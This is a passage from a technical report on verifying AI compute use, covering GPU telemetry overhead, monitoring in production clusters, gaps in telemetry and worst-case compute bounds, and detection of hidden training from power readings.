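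#### Slower training

Detailed measurement can slow down training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine basic values from each GPU once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, with no measurable slowdown. They contrast this with a monitor built on Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA debugging tool that reads detailed counters for each kernel. That monitor has a reported overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%, which means a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. This is partly because the tool often runs the same kernel several times to collect different counters.

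Most methods fall between these extremes. Deng and colleagues found that their log of collective operations increased the time per step on 32 GPUs from 1,116 to 1,119 milliseconds, or by 0.3%. Nsight Systems, another NVIDIA tool, increased it to 1,125 milliseconds when it recorded the timing of each kernel, and to 1,900 milliseconds when it also recorded which code had called the kernel.

When Zhou and colleagues left Nsight Systems on throughout training, a job on 8 GPUs produced invalid numbers and one on 32 GPUs froze. PyTorch's built-in profiler slowed training by 20 to 44% and eventually ran out of memory. Their own system slowed it by less than 2%, but they tested it on only 8 and 32 GPUs. In a synchronised job on 100,000 GPUs, every chip waits for the slowest, so small random delays could add up to a larger slowdown. Even a 2% slowdown would waste the compute of 2,000 GPUs.

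#### Delay and confidentiality

Alerts are useful against an intruder only if they arrive quickly. ByteDance's system detected 90% of stalled jobs within 15 seconds. It then identified the faulty GPU in under 20 seconds in about 60% of cases, and in under a minute in all of them. *CCL-D* (2026), another system that traces collective operations, takes up to six minutes to find the cause of a slow or frozen job. Tencent's system can flag a slow step within seconds but takes minutes to compare kernels across GPUs.

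Collecting more data does not necessarily speed up the response. NVIDIA gives the example of a training job that ran slowly for six hours before engineers traced the problem to one deteriorating network link. In such cases the necessary readings usually already exist, so NVIDIA recommends a short list of alerts, each with a specific action and someone responsible for it.

The most useful data for diagnosis is often the most sensitive. Power and temperature reveal little about a model's design, but a kernel trace lists the operations in order, and an expert could probably work out much of the architecture from it. Alibaba's customers often refuse to show their code even to the company that runs the cluster. *Penrose* (2025) proposes a way for chip makers to learn how customers use their GPUs without seeing individual data, by adding up encrypted histograms from many users. This would be less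 helpful to a treaty verifier, who needs to know about one particular operator.

### Monitoring in production clusters

*MegaScale* (2024) describes how ByteDance monitored training on more than 10,000 GPUs in 2023. Each machine regularly sent its status, error logs and network traffic to a central program. Since training traffic repeats with every step, a sharp drop raised an alert, and if traffic stopped completely, the program automatically began recovery. Timers on the main phases of each step ran continuously with negligible overhead. Their data showed that about 0.5% of the machines were unusually slow, which tests of individual GPUs had missed. One run restarted more than 100 times over several weeks, and the system handled over 90% of the faults without human help. Detection and diagnosis took less than ten minutes on average.

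A later ByteDance system still relies heavily on polling. It checks network equipment every 30 seconds, GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Because an unresponsive switch may recover by itself, the system waits for two failed checks in a row, which takes 60 seconds. Without these checks, most such faults would go unnoticed until the training software timed out, after about 10 minutes.

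Polling provides most of the possible improvement for obvious faults, but the remaining delay matters more as clusters grow. Polling every 30 seconds delays detection by 15 seconds on average. If a failure stopped a 100,000-GPU job every 18 minutes, as Meta's engineers expected, this delay alone would waste 1.4% of the cluster's time.

Frozen and slow jobs are harder to diagnose because all the machines seem to fail at once. In three months of ByteDance's records, 9.9% of incidents were frozen jobs, one of which took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. When the system now detects signs such as ten minutes without network traffic, it compares which line of code each machine has reached. Monitoring can also cause problems. In one case, a diagnostic tool slowed down the GPUs by removing a clock-speed setting.

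ByteDance built the collective-operation log to diagnose faults inside the communication library. Deng and colleagues tested it by introducing seven types of fault, such as a disabled network card or extra traffic, into a 32-GPU cluster. The log identified the cause each time within 13 seconds. When a network card was disabled or slowed, Nsight Systems showed the same pattern on every GPU, so its traces could not identify the faulty machine. In two months of production use, the log helped detect 13,221 interruptions, including every known one. Deng and colleagues could not establish how many alerts were false, because nobody knew the true cause of every incident.

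Tencent has traced every kernel on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs for over six months. In one job on about 10,000 GPUs, steps slowed from 30 seconds to more than 90. A separate hardware monitor reported a failed server port, so staff scheduled a network repair. But the traces showed that eight GPUs were slow at pure calculation, and replacing their machines solved the problem. In a job on about 500 GPUs, step time was constant but longer than expected. The system compared kernels between GPUs and found a group with slow communication. Tests then identified two machines with faulty internal links.

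The same system recorded a fault in a 4,000-GPU job without raising an alert. One GPU took 173 milliseconds for a calculation that took similar GPUs 92 milliseconds. The automatic analysis could not distinguish this from normal variation, because the job processed images of different sizes, which normally cause the time to vary by a factor of two or three. The GPUs also waited for each other at the end of each step, so all of them appeared equally slow. Engineers found the fault by manually examining the measurements, which contained all the evidence.

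### Triggered and random capture

Operators can avoid much of the overhead of monitoring by running lightweight measurements continuously and recording in detail only when something seems wrong. Alibaba's system normally only times each training step. It records every GPU in detail if the average of the last 50 steps is more than 5% longer than the shortest recent step, or if the job has done nothing for five times as long as a normal step. The recording lasts 20 seconds and includes hardware readings taken 10,000 times per second.

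Each GPU's recording takes up about 3 GB. The system reduces it to a 30 kB summary of how long each function held up training, how heavily it used the hardware and how much that use varied. It then looks for GPUs that differ from the rest, which took three minutes in a job with 3,400 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, the raw recordings would total 300 TB and the summaries 3 GB. Guan and colleagues report that the system explained 78 of 80 serious problems that Alibaba's earlier tools had failed to explain.

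A trigger based on average step time can miss brief problems. If steps normally take four seconds, a single six-second delay raises the 50-step average by only 3%. The recording also starts after the trigger, when a brief event may already be over. A rolling buffer solves this by always keeping the latest data and saving it when an alert occurs. ByteDance's log works similarly, with 512 MB of memory on each server and a day of stored history.

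Triggers can also miss constant problems. Tencent's 500-GPU job was consistently slow, so comparing its steps with earlier ones would not have raised an alert. ByteDance's trigger for slow jobs requires the data rate to halve or the time between operations to double. Deng and colleagues chose these thresholds because smaller changes often occur in healthy jobs.

A verifier would need different triggers, because an undeclared training run or data theft may not slow anything else down. ByteDance's system watches at most ten GPUs per job for signs of trouble, which works because a fault in one GPU soon stalls the others. It would not detect a separate job on GPUs it was not watching. More suitable triggers include an unexpected rise in outbound traffic or high power draw on chips that the operator has declared idle.

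Detailed recordings at random times would not depend on a trigger. Suppose a verifier records 100 randomly chosen GPUs for 20 seconds at a random time in each hour, producing about 7 TB of data a day. If an undeclared job uses 1,000 of the cluster's 100,000 GPUs, each hourly recording has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and over a day the verifier is practically certain to record part of the job. The verifier would still have to recognise the activity as training. Random recording is much weaker against short events. Even if the verifier recorded every GPU, a 160-second theft would overlap with an hourly recording only about 5% of the time, so continuously monitored counters on the edge links would be a better defence.

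## Missing data and what can be concluded from it

Every monitoring system has gaps, which are periods or devices for which expected readings are missing. IncidentHub's *Is CoreWeave Down?* reports that an incident of about two and a half hours in November 2026 left gaps in the audit logs of two zones at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. An engineer can usually ignore a short gap once the system works again, but a verifier has to consider what the chips could have done during it, which depends on why the readings are missing and what other records cover the same period.

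### Blanks, zeros and repeated values

A zero in the record can be a real measurement. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training cluster with 504 GPUs where reads from storage fell almost to zero once the servers had loaded their training data into memory. But some software writes a zero when a reading fails to arrive, which makes a chip with a broken sensor look idle, so it is safer to store a missing reading as missing.

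A monitoring system may repeat an old value after a device has stopped sending new ones. If the collector labels each value with its time of arrival, the old value looks current. A frozen counter then makes the device look idle, and a frozen power reading makes its load look very steady. Real power readings usually fluctuate a little, so a value that stays the same to the last digit for ten minutes is suspicious.

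A device that was never on the monitoring list leaves no visible gap in the data, and one that drops off the list can be almost as hard to notice. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which passes GPU readings to Prometheus, can keep working normally while omitting a failed GPU. If one of a server's four GPUs disappears from the data, the average utilisation may stay at 99% because the software averages the remaining three. Counting the GPUs that sent readings would reveal the loss.

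Event logs are similarly ambiguous, since an empty log can mean that nothing happened or that an event went unrecorded. In Lablup's cluster, error codes from the GPU driver identified the machine and time for 10 of 21 failures. The other 11 produced no code, including three GPU hardware faults, four machines that had only slowed down, and four failures with no known cause.

### Where readings get lost

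A reading goes from a sensor to an agent (a program that gathers readings on the server), then across a network to a collector and into storage, where it stays until the retention period ends. It can disappear at any of these stages.

In 2024, Microsoft lost more than two weeks of some customers' security logs because some monitoring agents failed to upload all their data. According to the company's review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the problem began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, after a fix to the log collection service triggered a bug in the agents. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a workaround, periodically restarting the agents or servers. This only partly worked, and some data is unrecoverable.

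Microsoft told customers that logs were missing from 2 to 19 September, according to Business Insider. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* gives an end date of 3 October for some services. The missing data included sign-in records, which security teams use to find intruders. Customers were unlikely to notice the problem because the services kept running normally.

On 14 November 2024, Cloudflare lost customer logs when it overloaded a central buffer, which stores data temporarily when later stages can't keep up (Cloudflare, 2024). A bug had produced a blank configuration, which indicated that no customers wanted their logs. Engineers reversed the change within five minutes, but a safety feature had already responded to the blank configuration by forwarding logs for every customer. The buffering system had to manage about 40 times as many buffers as usual, so it stopped responding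 and needed a full restart. Over about 3.5 hours, Cloudflare lost 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers, or roughly 360 billion entries at its usual rate. The system had built-in protection against this kind of overload, but nobody had configured it.

Data that was collected can also be unavailable later. In a study of GPU failures at a computing centre in Göttingen, Bidollahkhani et al. had complete telemetry archives for only 15 of 69 incidents. Retention limits also cause data to be deleted on a schedule. Microsoft raised the default retention period for some of its audit logs from 90 to 180 days after an earlier intrusion, but under either default, those logs would be gone seven months after an event.

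AI clouds have had similar incidents, though the known ones are shorter. IsDown's *Degraded Metrics Performance* (2026) reproduces a CoreWeave notice from February that warned of possible gaps in metrics after an incident of about an hour. IsDown's *Degraded metrics and logs in EU-NORTH* (2026) reports that customers in two European zones had missing metrics and logs for about an hour on 21 July. IsDown's *Metrics and monitoring unavailable in US-EAST* (2026) covers another incident that day, in which queries about American machines returned errors for 22 minutes. CoreWeave said that customers' jobs were unaffected in both July incidents, so the chips kept computing while customers could not see the readings.

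Readings can be temporarily unavailable without being lost. Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* lists a disruption on 2 September 2026 that made queries slow or unreliable for more than 21 hours, but CoreWeave lost no metrics. A verifier should therefore give delayed data time to arrive before treating it as missing.

#### The DCGM Exporter flaw

Until July 2026, outsiders could cause gaps in the telemetry of some GPU clusters. The security company Lava found that an attacker could crash DCGM Exporter, Nvidia's GPU monitoring tool, without logging in, by overloading a diagnostic feature with requests. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, that exposed the exporter to the internet, and that hundreds of them were at risk from the flaw.

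INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the vulnerability's severity at 8.2 out of 10. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* warns that an attack would disrupt GPU monitoring and alerts, and that a long one could destabilise the server. NVIDIA released a fix on 28 July, and AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions up to 4.8.2 as affected.

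A crashed exporter leaves the same gap in the data whether an attacker, an accident or the operator caused the crash. The verifier needs other evidence, such as the server's own logs, to tell these causes apart.

### Faults that silence their own monitor

Common statistical methods for filling in missing data assume that readings disappear at random. In a cluster, they often disappear because of the event the monitor was supposed to record. Bidollahkhani and colleagues examined five incidents in which GPUs "fell off the bus", meaning the server could no longer communicate with them. Temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no warning. In all five cases, some or all of the GPU readings disappeared at the time of the fault or immediately afterwards.

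This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the incidents came from only two servers. The researchers also used the drop in the number of readings to determine when each fault had occurred, so the close match in timing is partly a result of their method. Missing readings are still useful as a warning, because they were available before anyone acted on them. On 12 June 2025, readings disappeared at about 07:30 UTC, but the centre's health check did not detect the fault until many hours later.

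Monitoring can also cause the overload. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on 11 December 2024, when the company installed a new telemetry service across its clusters. The service made thousands of servers send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software that manages each cluster. The control planes of most large clusters failed, and engineers could not remove the service because they needed the control plane to do so. Alerts went off three minutes before customers were affected, but full recovery took more than four hours.

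OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster without finding a problem, because the load grew with cluster size. Stale copies of network addresses also delayed the discovery, because servers could use them to keep working for up to 20 minutes while the installation continued elsewhere.

For a verifier counting compute, how serious a gap in the data is depends on whether the chips could still work during it. A GPU that has lost its bus connection can't contribute to a hidden training run, so its missing readings are harmless once someone has confirmed the fault. The CoreWeave incidents in July are more worrying, even though customers' jobs were unaffected, because the chips could still work while readings were missing.

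### Detecting and preventing gaps

No single remedy covers every kind of loss.

| Remedy | What it reveals or prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Messages lost on the way to storage | Readings the device never sent |
| Heartbeats | A dead agent or connection | A broken sensor behind a working agent |
| Local buffering | Prevents loss while the network or collector is down | A failed sensor or agent |
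| Synchronised clocks | Stale or late readings, and gaps that coincide | Readings nobody took |
| Complete device inventory | Devices that were never listed or have dropped off | False readings from listed devices |
| Independent second measurement | Missing, frozen or falsely zero readings in the first | A fault that affects both |
| Tamper-evident log | Later deletions and changes | Readings that never entered the log |

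Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect missing messages. If a collector receives messages 1,041 and 1,043, the gap shows that 1,042 is missing. But if nothing arrives after 1,041, there is no gap, so the collector also needs heartbeats.

Buffering telemetry locally needs little storage. Lablup's cluster produced 126 GB of uncompressed telemetry in 55 days from 63 servers, or about 36 MB per server per day. A server could hold a week of readings in about 250 MB and send them after an outage. Cloudflare's case shows why such buffers should be tested under overload.

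Accurate clocks matter most when investigators compare several records. The sensor or server should label each reading with the time of measurement, so that the collector can recognise an old value. The Göttingen incident list gave only dates, and sometimes the date was when staff noticed a fault rather than when it happened. The researchers had to search up to three days of earlier records to find when the fault had likely occurred.

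An inventory check compares the devices that should exist with those that respond. Every 30 minutes, the Göttingen centre checks that each GPU's device file is present and uses NVIDIA's software to list all the GPUs. This finds a GPU that has dropped out, but a server missing from the operator's list of servers would never run the check. A verifier therefore needs an inventory based on a physical count or purchase records, in addition to the operator's software.

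A second measurement is useful only if it keeps working when the first fails. Lablup collected GPU, operating system and scheduler data separately. When one GPU failed, its server's count of hardware interrupts (signals from devices to the CPU) fell from about 300,000 every 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, so the operating system data showed the fault too. But the programs collecting the data all ran on the same server and would have stopped if it had crashed. A rack power meter that reports over a separate management network is more independent.

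In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so if an entry is changed or deleted, the hash in the next one no longer matches. An operator with the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the verifier should regularly receive the latest hash. This protects existing entries but does not prevent an operator from falsifying the original reading.

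Monitoring systems can also track their own performance. Bidollahkhani and colleagues took a detector that used only GPU readings and added data about the collection process, such as how many readings were collected and how long collection took. The average warning time of their best detector rose from 20 to 70 minutes. However, the median was only about 15 minutes, and the test events were unusual temperature patterns rather than confirmed failures.

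### Ignore, interpolate or assume the worst

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, loses all its readings for an hour. If a counter keeps running through the gap without resetting or overflowing, its next reading will give the total. Otherwise the verifier has three options.

Ignoring a gap in the telemetry counts the missing period as zero compute, so the total is too low if the chips kept running. Ignoring the gap is reasonable for estimating average utilisation if the data loss was random.

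Interpolation assumes that the missing hour resembled the hours on either side. At 40% utilisation, it adds 1.4×10²³ FLOP to the total. That is probably the best estimate if the operator is honest and the cluster is in the middle of a long run, but it would be wrong if the chips had failed, and it would miss any change of activity that began and ended within the gap.

Assuming the worst gives an upper limit:

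maximum unobserved compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × length of gap

For this cluster, the limit is 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3,600 s = 3.6×10²³ FLOP. This is 0.36% of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and 3.6% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips process 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the limit doubles to 7.2×10²³ FLOP.

For each real incident, the table shows the limit if this cluster lost every reading for as long as the incident lasted.

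| Length of gap | Maximum compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes (CoreWeave, July 2026) | 1.3×10²³ | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 2 hours 29 minutes (CoreWeave, November 2026) | 8.9×10²³ | 8.9% | 0.89% |
| 3.5 hours (Cloudflare) | 1.3×10²⁴ | 13% | 1.3% |
| 17 days (Microsoft, 2 to 19 September) | 1.5×10²⁶ | 1,470% | 147% |

An outage of a few hours can't hide an entire run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but one as long as Microsoft's could.

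The main disadvantage of this method, and of any compute budget based on peak speed, is that it overstates an honest operator's compute. Here, at 40% utilisation, it does so by a factor of 2.5.

Other records can reduce the limit on how much computing could have gone unrecorded. For example, a power meter may show that the chips were idle, and checkpoints can show whether a declared training run kept its normal pace. In the main phase of training on Lablup's cluster, the median interval between checkpoints was 133.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes. If someone had diverted all the GPUs for an hour, the next checkpoint would have been conspicuously late. This evidence depends on accurate checkpoint times, which normally come from the operator.

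### Setting a gap allowance

Honest operators also have gaps in their data, so an agreement could set an allowance for unobserved compute. Chip-hours are a convenient unit because they account for both the length of a gap and the number of chips affected. At the peak speed in the example, one chip-hour is at most 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP. An allowance of 5% of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 14 hours of missing data for the whole cluster.

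The four CoreWeave incidents in 2026 that may have left gaps in the data lasted about 4.9 hours in total. They affected different places, and one concerned only audit logs. Even if all four had hit a single cluster of 100,000 chips and every reading had been lost, at most 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP would have gone unrecorded, or 1.7% of 10²⁶. A 5% allowance for missing data therefore seems achievable for a well-run site. It would be much too generous for an agreement that aimed to rule out hidden runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, because 5% of 10²⁶ FLOP is half of such a run.

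#### Many small gaps

If a year-long record of activity on 100,000 chips is 99% complete, the missing 1% could contain 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP. Ruling out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP on this basis would require a record that is at least 99.7% complete, with no other unexplained compute.

It is unrealistic to assume the worst about an isolated gap of 30 seconds, because switching a cluster to another job takes time. Loading a checkpoint on Lablup's cluster took a median of 31 minutes. A verifier could reasonably interpolate across a few missing readings and assume the worst only for longer gaps. It would still have to limit the number of short gaps, because a job already in memory could resume much faster.

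Like other unexplained compute, gaps add up across months and sites. A 5% allowance that renewed every month would permit 6×10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and twenty clusters with separate monthly allowances of the same size would together have 10²⁶ FLOP in one month. A single allowance should therefore cover all sites and last at least as long as the longest plausible training run.

#### Gaps that the operator can choose

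The worst-case limit for compute is the same whether a gap is accidental or deliberate, which is its main advantage over interpolation. But a short event is much more likely to go unrecorded if the gap is deliberate. Suppose the monitor on a site's two 100 Gb/s edge links is down for 4.9 hours a year. The 160-second transfer of a 4 TB model has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of falling within a gap if the timing is random, but an operator who chooses the timing can ensure that it does. In one hour, those links could carry 90 TB, or 22 copies of the model.

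An allowance measured in hours is useless for outbound traffic, because the total gap would have to be shorter than 160 seconds to rule out one copy by the same method. Counters that keep running through an interruption are a better solution, with a second device on the same links in case the first fails.

Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to ambiguous findings, which could also apply to suspicious gaps in the data. The verifier could ask for an explanation or investigate the site more closely. The burden of an investigation gives the operator a reason to keep its instruments working. If the operator refuses to cooperate, the verifier could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Penalties that are partial, or imposed with some probability, would discourage an operator from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one.

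In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its chips during an investigation. An agreement could make this automatic by requiring the operator to stop the chips if monitoring is down for an hour, which would limit the unmonitored compute in each gap to 0.36% of 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $200,000 per hour, not counting the work lost in restarting the job. The pause would only help if the verifier could confirm it independently, for example with a power meter.

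Baker and colleagues also compare AI verification with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civilian nuclear sites. When some of its findings are ambiguous, the agency takes a new inventory of the site's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. This can resolve a gap in the records because uranium that was there before the gap should still be there afterwards. Counting a cluster's chips again would show whether any had left the building, but not what the chips had computed. For that, the verifier would need checkpoints, power readings or other evidence from the missing hours, so it has to arrange for a second record in advance.

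## Recognising training from hardware telemetry

A verifier with a complete record of a cluster's power, temperature and memory use must still work out what kind of work the chips were doing. The verifier could find out by reading the code, but operators have good reasons to refuse. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from readings that reveal no code, data or model parameters. In three experiments from 2026, this worked well on single GPUs and small servers. But at the measured error rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce thousands of false alarms an hour unless the verifier combined evidence from many chips or many hours.

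### Why training looks different

Inference needs only the forward pass. Training adds the backward pass, the optimiser update and, when several GPUs work together, the gradient exchange. Each of these steps has physical effects that sensors can detect.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In power recordings by Wang and colleagues, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't train without this extra energy use. That is true for a given number of tokens, but a verifier with only a power reading doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed, and training on one million tokens takes about as much computation as inference on three million.

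The ratio of computation to memory traffic does not reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) had a ratio in the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

The optimiser update, which has no equivalent in inference, is more distinctive. It reads and writes a lot of memory but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the most distinctive feature of training in a GPU's supply current.

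The gradient exchange affects both the network and the power supply. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group of 128 GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B would send about 131 gigabytes of gradients per second to the other groups. The same GPUs serving text would need about 85 kilobytes per second, or 1.5 million times less. Compressing gradients and exchanging them less often might reduce the training figure to 13 megabytes per second, still about 150 times the traffic for text.

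Power also dips while the GPUs wait for each other. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows regular drops across all eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model.

A repeating power pattern does not prove that a chip is training, because inference can produce one too. A chatbot first reads the prompt (prefill), which keeps the processing units busy, and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), which depends mainly on memory speed and uses less power. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests of similar length, the requests tend to finish and be replaced together, so the power rises and falls in a regular cycle.

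### Three experiments

Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine basic values, such as power and memory use, read from each GPU once per second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

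The recordings were split into 30-second windows, each described by 166 features, such as how much the power varied and how regularly it repeated. A random forest, which combines the votes of a set of decision trees, then classified the windows with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Classification was almost as accurate with five-second windows, so an alert doesn't need to wait for a 30-second window.

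The researchers developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every further use of it. Disguises missing from its examples are a better test, and it detected these 92% of the time on average. The averages were 87% and 43% for two families designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and it caught one much simpler disguise only 59% of the time. Some disguises made the CPU work much harder, which a power meter at the wall socket showed clearly but the GPU's readings did not.

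Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made five-second recordings at about 10 million samples per second. Their 930 recordings of undisguised workloads covered 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

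The very high sampling rate was unnecessary. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples per second, because nearly all of the signal from AI work is below 20 kilohertz. Operators may also accept a slower probe more readily, since other researchers have recovered model architectures, and even parameters, from fast physical measurements of GPUs.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, which reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had examples of only the other three. The detection rate was at least 99% for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip of an optimiser update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

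However, the inference recordings included only prefill, so the 97% accuracy is weak evidence of how often this classifier would misclassify a chatbot generating answers as a training run.

Kimpson also measured an H200's supply current but fitted a detector only to permitted work, which was prefill and decode with a 168-million-parameter language model, plus an idle chip. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual window is separated from the rest after only a few splits, so it gets a high score.

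Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of decode and idle scored above it. The monitor started a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger an alarm.

The recordings totalled 23.4 hours. Those from the test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time.

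### Forbidden work or undeclared work

Scher and Thiergart had described both approaches before these experiments. A classifier needs examples of forbidden workloads, including ones disguised in any way the verifier can think of, and it has to work on the operator's chips even if the examples came from other chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could probably defeat such a classifier by accepting somewhat slower training.

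The proposed alternative to a classifier is to give inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors confirm that the chips are doing approved work and record the power draw at the same time. Later, they only need to check that the power draw still matches the recording. This makes training harder to hide, because it has to resemble one particular approved job, whereas a classifier can be fooled by training that resembles any kind of inference.

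A classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training, while an alarm from Kimpson's check means only that the work differs from the declaration. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, when a classifier fitted to the same chip raised no alarm. The check also flagged a run that calculated every update to the model and then discarded it, so that no model was trained. The sensible response to such an alarm, as to a suspicious gap in the data, is to ask the operator for an explanation.

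The main drawback of a declared-work check is that the verifier has to record every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the check flagged every window of it. The recordings also have to cover several days. In a rough test, the check wrongly flagged 29% of decode windows from other days when its reference came from one short session. With the full reference, recorded over several sessions, it flagged 0.6% on the test day.

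The check therefore seems best suited to a site that runs a few stable, declared services. A cloud provider has thousands of customers who change their software without notice, so its reference would constantly be out of date. A classifier is probably more practical there, even though it is weak against new disguises.

In Kimpson's results, the declared-work check and the classifier fitted to the same chip both found all 188 episodes. The classifier raised three false alarms in 28 minutes of decode and the check raised none, but 28 minutes is too short to show reliably which method is more accurate.

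Moving a classifier to new conditions caused bigger problems. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own. The one fitted with disguised examples detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of ordinary prefill. The one fitted without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the classifiers' performance on the original data.

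### Loud and silent failures

A declared-work check depends entirely on a two-part reference. The detector learns what permitted work looks like from the first part, called the fit, and the second sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either part is incomplete or contains training.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
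| Only decode in both parts | Detected | In alarm 99.97% of the time when idle | Loud |
| Only decode in the fit, decode and idle in the threshold part | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training in the threshold part | Hardest run missed | Fewer flags than normal | Silent |
| Training in the fit | Some kinds missed | Fewer flags than normal | Silent |

A failure that causes false alarms is a nuisance, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. For example, if both parts of the reference contain only decode, an idle chip looks unfamiliar and sets off the alarm almost continuously. The inspectors can then record the work missing from the reference and try again.

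A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor appears to be working. Suppose the inspectors fit the detector to decode alone but include idle in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle windows score high because the detector was not fitted to them, so the threshold rises until most of them fall below it. Hidden training then falls below it too. The higher threshold also conceals other omissions from the fit, such as prefill, which the monitor no longer flags.

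An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by running training while the inspectors record the reference. When training made up a few per cent of the threshold recordings, detection of the hardest hidden run fell from 100% to zero. Such a small share is enough because the highest-scoring 5% of windows set the threshold. If the recordings used to fit the detector contain training, the detector instead learns to treat it as normal.

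The obvious safeguard is to run known training and check that the alarm goes off. This test would immediately expose the fault when idle periods had raised the threshold, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while a working one flagged all of them.

The same test can miss a contaminated threshold. Even when training in the recordings used to set the threshold had raised it enough to hide the hardest run completely, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training. Ordinary training differs more from the declared work than training that shares the chip with inference does, so it still scored above the raised threshold. A useful test therefore needs training that resembles the declared work about as closely as a hidden run might.

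Testing a monitor on one kind of training is not enough. When the data used to fit the monitor included some training activity, it missed a run that updated all of a model's parameters but still caught every window of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters. A verifier who tested it only with low-rank adaptation would have concluded that it worked.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the reference recordings and hold back some recordings of each declared workload for testing. He compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

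### False alarms in a large cluster

An error rate of 3% sounds low, but a large cluster produces a huge number of windows. With one 30-second window after another, each GPU produces 120 windows per hour, so 100,000 GPUs produce 12 million. If none of the GPUs is training, Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate gives:

12,000,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 367,000 flagged windows per hour

If 1,000 of the GPUs were secretly training, the classifier would correctly flag about 119,000 windows per hour and wrongly flag 364,000, so only a quarter of the flags would be genuine. The false-positive rate might be lower at a site where the verifier can calibrate the classifier, since accuracy was above 99% on most individual GPU models. But even a rate of 0.5% would produce 60,000 false flags an hour.

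Kimpson's monitor counts alarms, each of which can cover many windows. One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU corresponds to about 11,000 per hour on 100,000 GPUs. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so its 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 300 to 63,000 per hour.

The estimate also applies to a mostly idle cluster. There were no false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 per GPU per hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy GPUs would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour.

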